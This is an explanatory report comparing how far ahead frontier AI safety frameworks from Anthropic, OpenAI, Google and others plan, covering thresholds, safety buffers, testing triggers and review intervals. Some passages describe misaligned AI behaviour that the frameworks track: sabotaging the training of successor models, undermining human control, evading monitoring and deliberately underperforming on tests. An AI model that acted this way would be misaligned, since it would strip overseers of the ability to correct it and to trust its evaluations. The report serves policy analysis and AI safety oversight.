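# How far ahead frontier AI risk frameworks look

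## What it means for a risk framework to look ahead

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model that counts as frontier today will probably lose that status to newer models within a year or two. The companies that build frontier models, like many governments, worry that a future one will help people make biological weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks, or will do AI research well enough to lead to even more dangerous models. Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a policy that describes which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them.

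A risk framework that looks ahead deals largely with models that do not exist yet. The people who write it have to guess what the next models will be able to do, and how soon, and leave enough time to get protections ready. Officials who write AI laws and national strategies face the same problem.

### If-then commitments

Most frameworks are based on a conditional promise. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the foreign-policy think tank Carnegie Endowment, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or even development until they are. X is the capability threshold, a described level of ability, and Y is the set of safeguards, such as misuse filters, monitoring and protection against theft.

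In the primer's example, the feared capability is acting as a virtual expert who advises people on building chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it could give a substantial chance of success, say above 10 percent, to a malicious person who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer may then release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run it and strip out its refusals. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor store it.

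People can sign the same promise even if they disagree about when, or whether, dangerous models will arrive. Someone who expects them next year expects safeguards by then, while someone who thinks they will never come expects to pay for little beyond some testing. The promise also helps a company plan. If it expects the capability in a given number of years, it knows what its security and misuse teams must have ready by then, though this works only if the estimate is roughly right or the tests give enough warning.

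It is hard to test directly whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because volunteers would have to try to build one, which nobody will do. The Carnegie Endowment lists several substitutes: laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, experiments in which a human expert stands in for the AI, and, most common in 2024, sets of questions about biology and chemistry. The questions are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them would probably be little help in building a weapon, and a developer that acts as soon as a model does well has some time before models gain the real capability.

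### From the first policies to Seoul

*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (METR, 2023) was an early outline of a framework that looks ahead. Its stated aim was to keep protective measures ahead of whatever dangerous capabilities AI systems have. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A week before the outline appeared, Anthropic (2023), the company behind the Claude models, had put the first such policy into effect. Anthropic based the policy's structure on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each "AI Safety Level" paired a description of capabilities with a set of safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet the safeguards in time.

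The British government advocated the same approach that autumn under the name "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic welcomed the move in *Responsible Capability Scaling*. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*.

Days later, the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Samsung and China's Zhipu, had agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in France in early 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and monitor how close its models came to them. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments are voluntary and contain no figure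 for how often a company should test or how much margin it should keep.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published framework by December 2025, nine of which used capability thresholds. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have also built on this approach.

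### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

People who call a framework "forward-looking" may mean any of several things. Suppose a company publishes a framework in January and commits to reviewing it within twelve months. Those twelve months are the review interval. Its staff test their models every three months, which is the evaluation interval. The tests raise an alert when a model has half the ability described by a threshold in the framework, and the remaining half is the safety buffer. The alert comes in June. At the current rate of progress, a model will reach the threshold in December, so the company has six months of warning time to finish its safeguards. The framework's planning horizon ends at its threshold for helping novices make known pathogens, because it makes no provision for anything more advanced.

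A company can choose four of these, but warning time depends on how fast the models improve, which the company can only estimate. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2023 when it committed to forecast risks so that it would have lead time for safety and security measures.

A framework can do well on one of the five and badly on another. Anthropic's first policy was careful about testing. The company would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) and every three months, and it aimed for a sixfold buffer. But its planning horizon was deliberately short. Anthropic defined level 2, which its models were on, and level 3, the next one up, and promised to define level 4 before it trained its first level-3 model. It wrote that an attempt to define every level at once "would almost certainly not stand the test of time".

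Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had nearly the reverse combination. One of its thresholds described a model that could fully automate AI research and development, a distant prospect at the time. The company promised only to review the framework "periodically".

Frequent reporting doesn't guarantee that a framework looks far ahead either. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires the company to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In the same policy, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Someone who reads the reports may therefore understand the current risk quite well without knowing what result would trigger the next step.

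### The arithmetic of reviews and buffers

If a measure of capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*R*/*d*) over a review interval of *R* months. With a yearly review (*R* = 12), the measure grows about 3.3 times between reviews if *d* is 7, and 8 times if *d* is 4. At the first review, the models would therefore be several times better, on that measure, than those available when the framework was written. Both doubling times are illustrations; measured values vary with the ability in question and the period.

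The buffer takes one more step. Call its size *b*, counted in doublings, so that the alert sounds when a model reaches 2^(−*b*) of the threshold level. Progress from the alert level to the threshold then takes *b* × *d* months. The company cannot use all of that time. In the worst case a model passes the alert level the day after a test, and nobody notices until the next one, *E* months later. The safeguards then take *P* months to prepare. The buffer is large enough only if

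*b* × *d* ≥ *E* + *P*

If tests are three months apart and preparation takes six months, the buffer must cover nine months of progress. With a doubling time of seven months, that is about 1.3 doublings, so the alert must trigger at about 41 percent of the threshold level. With a doubling time of four months, it is 2.25 doublings, and the alert must trigger at about 21 percent.

| Doubling time (illustrative) | Growth between yearly reviews | Alert level with 6 months of preparation | Alert level with 24 months of preparation |
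|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 41% of threshold | 7% of threshold |
| 4 months | 8 times | 21% of threshold | 1% of threshold |

A buffer can also become too small because progress speeds up. If a company sized its buffer for the seven-month pace and progress then accelerates to the four-month pace, its 1.3 doublings last only about five months. Three of those may pass before the next test, leaving roughly two months for safeguard work that needs six. More frequent testing has a limited effect because most of the gap comes from the time that the safeguards take. At the four-month pace, even continuous testing would raise the permissible alert level only from 21 to 35 percent.

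The inequality assumes that progress continues while the company prepares. A company that stops training at the alert can leave *P* out for its own models, and Anthropic relied on this in 2023. A model that just missed the alert at one test could be almost four times further along in effective compute at the next, which would leave a factor of only 1.5 from the sixfold buffer. Anthropic planned to pause while it built its safeguards, so it did not need to fit that work into the remaining margin. As Williams and Freund describe, it dropped the pause commitment in February 2026 on the ground that a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones. Without a pause, preparation has to fit into the warning time.

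It may not fit for the most demanding safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of models crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect a model against state-backed attackers in that time, short of a pause or something with a similar effect. The last column of the table shows the difficulty. If preparation takes 24 months, the alert has to sound at 7 percent of the threshold level, or at 1 percent. At 1 percent, it would sound for models that hardly anyone considers dangerous. A very large buffer would therefore produce the constant false alarms that METR worried about in 2023.

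### Why a score is an imperfect stand-in for danger

All these calculations treat capability as one number that doubles. That number is usually a benchmark score or a task time horizon, neither of which measures danger directly. A task time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

Part of the problem is the scale used to measure capability. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100 percent, so it cannot keep doubling. The length of tasks a model can complete can keep doubling, but nobody has shown that a model that handles tasks twice as long is twice as dangerous. The danger might hardly change over several doublings, then jump when a model gains the one skill an attacker lacked. A figure such as "41 percent of the threshold" is therefore only a rough measure of how close a model is to being dangerous, even though the arithmetic is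 exact.

A score also depends on how hard the testers try. Carnegie Endowment notes that the same model may do much better with different prompts, further training or more tools, and that it may do deceptively well on questions that resemble its training data. In 2023, Anthropic tried to allow for scores that were too low by counting a dangerous capability as present if extra work costing less than 1 percent of the original training could bring it out.

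The danger from a model with a given score also depends on society's defences. Tighter controls on DNA synthesis, for example, could make a biological weapon infeasible even for someone with an expert adviser. Anthropic therefore left room to move a model down a level if those defences improved.

Frameworks usually allow for imprecise early tests by setting cautious thresholds. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, which covers models still below the frontier, treats simple benchmarks as only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities and sets its thresholds low for that reason. Low thresholds guard against a late alert, but they don't show whether a model that triggers one is dangerous. Looking back after two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run. It could therefore no longer make a strong case that the risk was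 low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Better evidence had to come from slow studies with people in real laboratories, and more powerful models were available by the time such a study finished.

If a company waits for firm evidence before it starts on its safeguards, that delay also belongs on the right-hand side of the inequality, with *E* and *P*. If the decisive study takes three months, then at the slower pace the alert has to sound at about 30 percent of the threshold level instead of 41 percent, and at the faster pace it has to sound at about 13 percent instead of 21 percent.

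## The most advanced capabilities that company policies plan for

A company can set the size of a safety buffer only after it has described the threshold the buffer protects. The highest threshold in a framework is also the furthest point the framework plans for.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published detailed thresholds, though they sort them differently. Anthropic lists four in the July 2026 version of its policy. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model would create an unprecedented kind of threat. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier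 Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind first published in 2024, has "critical capability levels" for severe harm and, since April 2026, lower "tracked capability levels" for significant but not severe harm.

### From known weapons to new ones

The lowest thresholds concern people who want a known weapon but lack the skill to make one. A model reaches Anthropic's first threshold if it could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High level for biology is similar, with the model's help measured against what a novice could have done using the tools of 2021. Google's critical level covers attackers with low to medium resources.

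None of these definitions contains a number, whereas the Carnegie Endowment's example included a 10 percent chance of success. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 text, points out that OpenAI's wording leaves open whether a model must help 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. Two companies could therefore test equally capable models, apply nearly identical wording and reach opposite conclusions.

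In cybersecurity, OpenAI's High level applies to a model that automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The same critic worried about the word "automates", because a model might make human hackers far more effective well before it could work alone. Google's level instead depends on how much a model helps with high-impact attacks. None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks.

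Another group of thresholds covers the danger that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's threshold applies once people rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and some capacity for deception, so that the systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Google has a tracked level for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that the company cannot rule out that they would seriously undermine human control. OpenAI puts comparable abilities, such as undermining safeguards or deliberately doing badly on tests, into "Research Categories". It studies these and lists potential responses,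 but has not yet set High and Critical levels for them.

At more advanced levels, some policies plan for weapons that nobody has made before. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that could use a model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. The team could then design and deploy a weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. OpenAI's Critical level for biology covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or one that can run the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human intervention. Google has no separate level for new biological agents.

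To reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, a model would have to be able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

### How each company defines automated AI research

Anthropic and Google reserve their most demanding safeguards for automated AI research, because a model that can improve AI could soon lead to other dangerous capabilities. OpenAI also worries about this acceleration, but its response at the Critical level is the same in all three of its risk areas. Anthropic's threshold covers models that fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in any field where fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now, though, Anthropic tests only for AI research,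 and it will consider the threshold met if a model passes either of two tests.

In the first test, Anthropic asks whether its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as no more than five times the cost of the staff. A model that could replace only nine in ten researchers would not pass, however much it sped up the work of the rest.

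The second test covers that case. It is met only if Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress at twice both the pace it would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it saw over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused much of the doubling, and that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

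Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, and because progress compounds, this more than doubles the growth in a year. In Anthropic's example, a developer uses 3 times as much computing power each year and makes its methods 3 times as efficient, so the effective scale of its training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 times in two. At double the pace, it would grow 81 times in one year.

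If computing power still grew only threefold, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold in one year to make up the rest, as much as it normally does in three. At this pace, a sixfold safety buffer, the size Anthropic aimed for in 2023, would last about five months instead of about ten.

As Anthropic notes, doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, experiments also need computing power, and better algorithms account for only perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress. A company's engineers could therefore work much faster while the company was still far from meeting Anthropic's second test.

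OpenAI also sets out two ways to reach its Critical level for self-improvement. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. The faster pace must hold "sustainably for several months".

Google has two critical levels instead. The lower one applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", making progress substantially faster than it was historically. The higher one applies to a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

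| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing researchers | All research scientists and engineers, within five times the cost | A superhuman research-scientist agent; no cost limit | Any team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost |
| Faster progress | 2 times the earlier pace | 5 times the 2024 pace, for several months | "Substantially" faster than historical rates |
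| Can a model meet the speed test before progress accelerates? | Yes, if Anthropic expects the acceleration | No | No |

Google's lower level, taken literally, cannot give advance warning, because no one can tell that a model has reached it until Google has used the model and progress has sped up. Google recommends stronger protection against theft at this level because a thief could use the model to build more powerful ones, but a thief could do so just as well with a model that Google had not yet used.

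A practical reason for Google's approach is that the company doesn't expect any outsider to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own experience is good evidence of what its models can do. Google also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, which may give it some of the warning that the definition doesn't provide.

Outsiders would struggle to check any of these judgements. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 assessment relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's own research tests and its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

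### Does OpenAI's Critical level trigger too late?

The May 2026 online essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the threshold would trigger too late. It dismisses the leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, because a company that already has one would have no time left to prepare. For the lagging indicator, it takes "several months" to mean six and estimates that the equivalent of roughly three years of progress would accumulate before the threshold triggered.

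Six months at five times the normal pace is 30 months of progress, so two and a half years is the more accurate figure. If "several" means three months, the total is only 15 months. OpenAI's own example describes a generational improvement sped up to four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. At four weeks each, six months would allow six improvements in a row, each as large as the step from o1 to o3.

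In another respect the critic's estimate is too low. It assumes that the pace of progress jumps overnight to five times its earlier rate, which the critic acknowledged was generous to OpenAI. If the pace rose steadily over a year, that year would contain three years' worth of progress before the "several months" began. The complaint about lateness therefore still holds after the arithmetic is corrected.

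The critic also contrasted OpenAI's factor of five with Anthropic's factor of two, but the companies use different baselines. OpenAI's is the pace of progress in 2024. If progress has since sped up for other reasons, such as larger budgets, five times the 2024 pace is less than five times the recent pace. Anthropic's test still looks likely to trigger earlier, especially since the company can act on an acceleration it expects but has not yet seen.

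The critic also objected that nobody could measure the lagging indicator. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or say how to compare one release with another. The critic cited an estimate by the research group Epoch of how fast developers make pre-training (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) more efficient. The estimate's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a roughly threefold range. The objection is fair, but it may apply even more strongly to Anthropic, because a doubling is easier to miss in such uncertain data than a fivefold increase.

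The critic wanted independent evaluators to decide when a model has crossed the threshold. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used outside evaluators in biology and cybersecurity but not in self-improvement. In the essay, the critic tentatively proposed halting development when METR estimates that a model's task time horizon, at a 50 percent success rate, is above two months. That is about how long a good researcher takes to write a paper for a leading machine-learning conference.

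The critic hoped that this would leave roughly two years to prepare if time horizons doubled every 3.5 months. Two years is about seven doublings, so models would have to start from a horizon of about three working hours, and a longer starting horizon would leave less time. The proposed measure is also difficult to use because, according to *My picture of the present in AI*, models have mostly saturated METR's older time-horizon benchmark at that success rate.

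OpenAI did not reply in the discussion below the essay. A commenter there objected to waiting and gave reasons to stop immediately. The critic agreed that this would be ideal, but thought a future red line would be more politically acceptable.

In its framework, OpenAI sets the High level for self-improvement at a model that has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. By that point, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety research and security that Critical models will need, but the only safeguard it requires at the High level is stronger security.

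### Which responses the companies have settled in advance

OpenAI promises to halt further development at all three of its Critical levels until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. It has therefore not yet decided what would make it safe to continue. Read literally, the promise could let development resume once OpenAI had specified these measures, even if they were not yet in place, although the framework elsewhere also requires safeguards during development.

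OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor and judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased. The May 2026 critic called this an escape hatch. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is more favourable to the clause, partly because the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate.

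Anthropic has nearly the reverse arrangement for automated research. It lists work that it will do whatever its competitors do:

- run ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems
- assess the behaviour of its Claude models systematically, including by studying their internal workings
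- make its own staff better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders who take part in its bug bounty programmes
- publish its findings and have at least one independent expert review them

Anthropic does not promise to stop. It also recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry. A developer would have to make a strong argument that neither state-backed users nor its own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this standard alone, though it has made some commitments that depend on what other developers do.

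The company takes the same approach to new chemical and biological weapons. It will extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It thinks such models probably need stronger security, but includes this only among the industry recommendations.

Google specifies security levels in advance, using a scale from the research institute RAND for how well a developer protects its model weights. It recommends level 3 for a model that has accelerated AI research and level 4 for one that can automate it, but says the whole field must adopt level 4. Google can also accept weaker security if that matches what other developers use for similar models.

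Google's other safeguards are less settled. The company might wait until a model reaches the level to choose specific safeguards, because it cannot always anticipate what will be appropriate. Under its fixed procedure, staff develop and test safeguards and write a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) for an internal body to approve. Google requires this approval for release and high-risk internal use, but not for further development.

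These gaps affect how much warning a company needs. If it has not chosen its safeguards, the preparation time *P* has to include designing them as well as building them.

### What other developers cover

The most common threats in the twelve company policies that METR surveyed in December 2025 are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Eight of the twelve include conditions for halting development. None comes from a Chinese company, although one, Zhipu, agreed at the Seoul summit to publish a framework.

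| Developer | Risks covered, December 2025 | Automated AI research | Conditions for halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Not listed | Development and deployment |
| Microsoft | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | Part of advanced autonomy | Development and deployment |
| Amazon | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Separate category | Deployment only |
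| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | Not listed separately | Deployment only |
| Zhipu (China) | No published framework listed | None | None |

Meta and Microsoft plan about as far ahead as OpenAI on biology. In Meta's most advanced scenario, a group with extensive resources uses a model to speed up the development of a new biological agent. Microsoft's critical level includes meaningful help for an expert developing a highly dangerous new weapon. But Meta's framework has no threshold for a model that speeds up AI research, so it doesn't look as far ahead as those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all plan for automated research. Unlike the other companies, xAI relies mainly on numerical benchmarks, which make a threshold easier to check but measure the danger only indirectly.

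### Beyond automated research

None of the three most detailed frameworks has a threshold above fully automated AI research. Google warns that anyone with a model capable of this and enough computing power could reach much more powerful capabilities "in a short amount of time". The companies' plans therefore stop at the point where they expect new capabilities to start arriving fastest.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how much superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may exceed human capabilities.

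Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that OpenAI's proposed limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. However, OpenAI did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, since OpenAI did propose a way to measure progress, but a company cannot know when to stop until the limit has a number.

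The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss, which they measure after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, when the model learns from feedback to solve problems, write code and behave as its developers want.

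Perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power because it also reflects more efficient training methods, according to a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, considered perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, even though competitors can use them to see where the company stands.

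Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in response. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The first is that loss doesn't capture anything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

凤凰网, a Chinese news site, reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Kaplan used OpenAI's models as examples. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first even though it is the weaker model.

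In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress by studying models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad capability index rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it would, especially if companies under a cap could improve their models only through later training and more computing power at the time of use. If progress did continue under a cap, a perplexity limit would differ from the thresholds in the frameworks, because models could keep gaining dangerous capabilities without crossing it.

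Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure, with almost no disadvantage to themselves, by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. The third is that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

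Kaplan therefore wants companies to track, alongside loss, a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic must also judge this speedup in its second test for automated research, so a shared limit based on the speedup would face the same difficulty of separating the effect of AI from that of more staff and computing power.

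## How often companies review their policies and test their models

A company whose framework stops at fully automated AI research can still extend its plan later, as long as it revises its policy before models reach that point and its tests show in time how close the models are.

### What the companies promise

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), staff review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if they have good reason to think that it no longer works or that the company isn't following it. They can then change the thresholds, tests or safeguards.

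Anthropic has no deadline for revising its policy. The officer responsible for it proposes changes "as needed", and the board approves them. The company only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice of a change.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining what dangers its models pose and why it thinks the benefits justify them. Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so the latest full account may be seven months old just before the next one appears. A capability that doubles every four months would grow 3.4-fold in that time.

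Extra analyses partly fill this gap. Anthropic must publish one whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly. For a model that only its own staff use, it must publish one within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. This deadline doesn't depend on when staff began using the model.

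About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it has followed its main procedures. The reviewer could find that a Risk Report was late, but would not judge whether the report's conclusions were right.

OpenAI made looser promises when it announced the second version of its framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company called the framework a "living document" and said it expected to keep updating it, but gave no date for the next review. It also promised to publish its test findings with each frontier release.

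| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the policy | No fixed interval | "Living document"; no interval in the 2025 announcement | At least once a year |
| Reports on models | Every 3 to 6 months | With each frontier release | No fixed interval |
| What prompts further tests or analysis | A significantly more capable or riskier model | Frequent model improvements, using automated tests | A new frontier model, or material gains after further training |

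### What triggers a test

The early policies called for testing after a set increase in effective compute, to catch large new training runs, and after a set period of time, to catch smaller improvements such as those from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Anthropic's 2023 thresholds were a fourfold increase and three months. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

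At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's later example, effective compute takes about 7.6 months to grow fourfold, so the three-month trigger would normally come first. The compute trigger was still a useful safeguard because it comes sooner when progress speeds up. At 81-fold yearly growth, a fourfold increase takes 3.8 months.

Anthropic relaxed its timetable after a year. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that staff had to rush to meet the shorter one when they could have been improving the tests. This is reasonable, since a poor test can miss a dangerous capability however often a company runs it. Some of Anthropic's tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step.

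The same revision removed the sixfold safety buffer. That buffer would still have covered the longer interval, since effective compute growing ninefold a year triples in six months. But Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict how large a buffer it needed. It replaced the buffer with a requirement to estimate informally how further progress would affect test results.

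Neither company's current policy has a compute trigger. Testing at Google now works roughly as follows:

1. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, staff carry out a full assessment of how close it is to each threshold. They may skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.
2. After further training, they check various saved versions of the model for meaningful new capabilities or large gains in performance, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size.
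3. They may also run short versions of the dangerous-capability tests to confirm that the model is still below the thresholds.
4. If the gains could undermine Google's case that the risk is acceptable, staff repeat the full assessment before releasing the new version.

Anthropic ties its analyses to particular models and to its Risk Reports. OpenAI has built automated tests that it can repeat often, and uses slower expert studies to check that the tests measure the right things. OpenAI explained that better reasoning methods let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run. A trigger based only on training compute could miss such improvements.

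Tests tied to releases become more frequent when a company releases models faster, which is an advantage over testing at a fixed interval. But a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. This matters most for automated AI research, because a model can speed up the development of its successors without being released. Google says it manages risks throughout development "as appropriate", but it requires the full assessment only before external release. Anthropic's extra analyses also cover internal models.

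### Google's alert thresholds

Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each of its critical levels. A model should trigger the alert if it might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary by a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, distinguishes alert thresholds from Google's tracked levels. An alert means that a more dangerous capability may be near, whereas a model at a tracked level already has a capability that could cause significant harm.

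Suppose Google's assessments are six months apart and a capability doubles every four months. The capability grows 2.8-fold between assessments, so the alert threshold can be no higher than about 35 percent of the critical level. A model just below that threshold would not trigger the alert and could be almost at the critical level by the next assessment, leaving hardly any time to prepare. If safeguards take another six months to put in place, the threshold has to be 12.5 percent or lower.

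In the inequality *b* × *d* ≥ *E* + *P*, Google's definition covers the evaluation interval *E* but not the preparation time *P*. This gap is more serious for protection against theft than for misuse filters, because Google can delay a release while it builds the filters, but thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists.

When a model triggers an alert, Google staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. If they judge the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, they may move the alert threshold instead. This makes sense after a false alarm, but Google does not publish a rule for how far the threshold may move. The GovAI commentary also notes that the company doesn't say when it would consult outside experts.

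Under the 2024 version of its framework, Google DeepMind would pause deployment or development if safeguards were not ready, or take further measures such as more precise tests. The current framework does not call for these steps when a model triggers an alert.

Google also says it "may" test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if faster-than-expected progress suggests that the safety buffer is no longer adequate. It doesn't commit to doing either, and it doesn't say what rate of progress would be too fast.

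### How often the policies have changed

Google has comfortably kept to its yearly interval. Google DeepMind lists versions from 17 May 2024, 4 February 2025, 22 September 2025 and 17 April 2026, with the gaps shrinking from 263 to 230 to 207 days. OpenAI published its first version in December 2023 and its second about 16 months later, in April 2025, and it began another rewrite in 2026. A capability that doubles every four months grows 16-fold in 16 months and 3.3-fold in Google's shortest gap.

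Anthropic has published versions of its policy at much less regular intervals. It published four in the first 20 months, none in the next nine, and then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

| Anthropic's version | Days since the previous one | Main changes | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | 392 | Added a threshold for AI research; lengthened the test interval; removed the fixed buffer | Further ahead, but looser |
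| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | 167 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; dropped the promise to define the next level early | Further ahead, but looser |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | 44 | Excluded more kinds of insider from its security standard | Looser |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | 286 | Dropped the pause commitment; added Risk Reports and dated safety goals | Looser, with more reporting |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | 37 | Explained what doubling the pace of progress means | Clarification after readers' comments |
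| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | 27 | Let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews | Stronger oversight |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | 27 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Correction |
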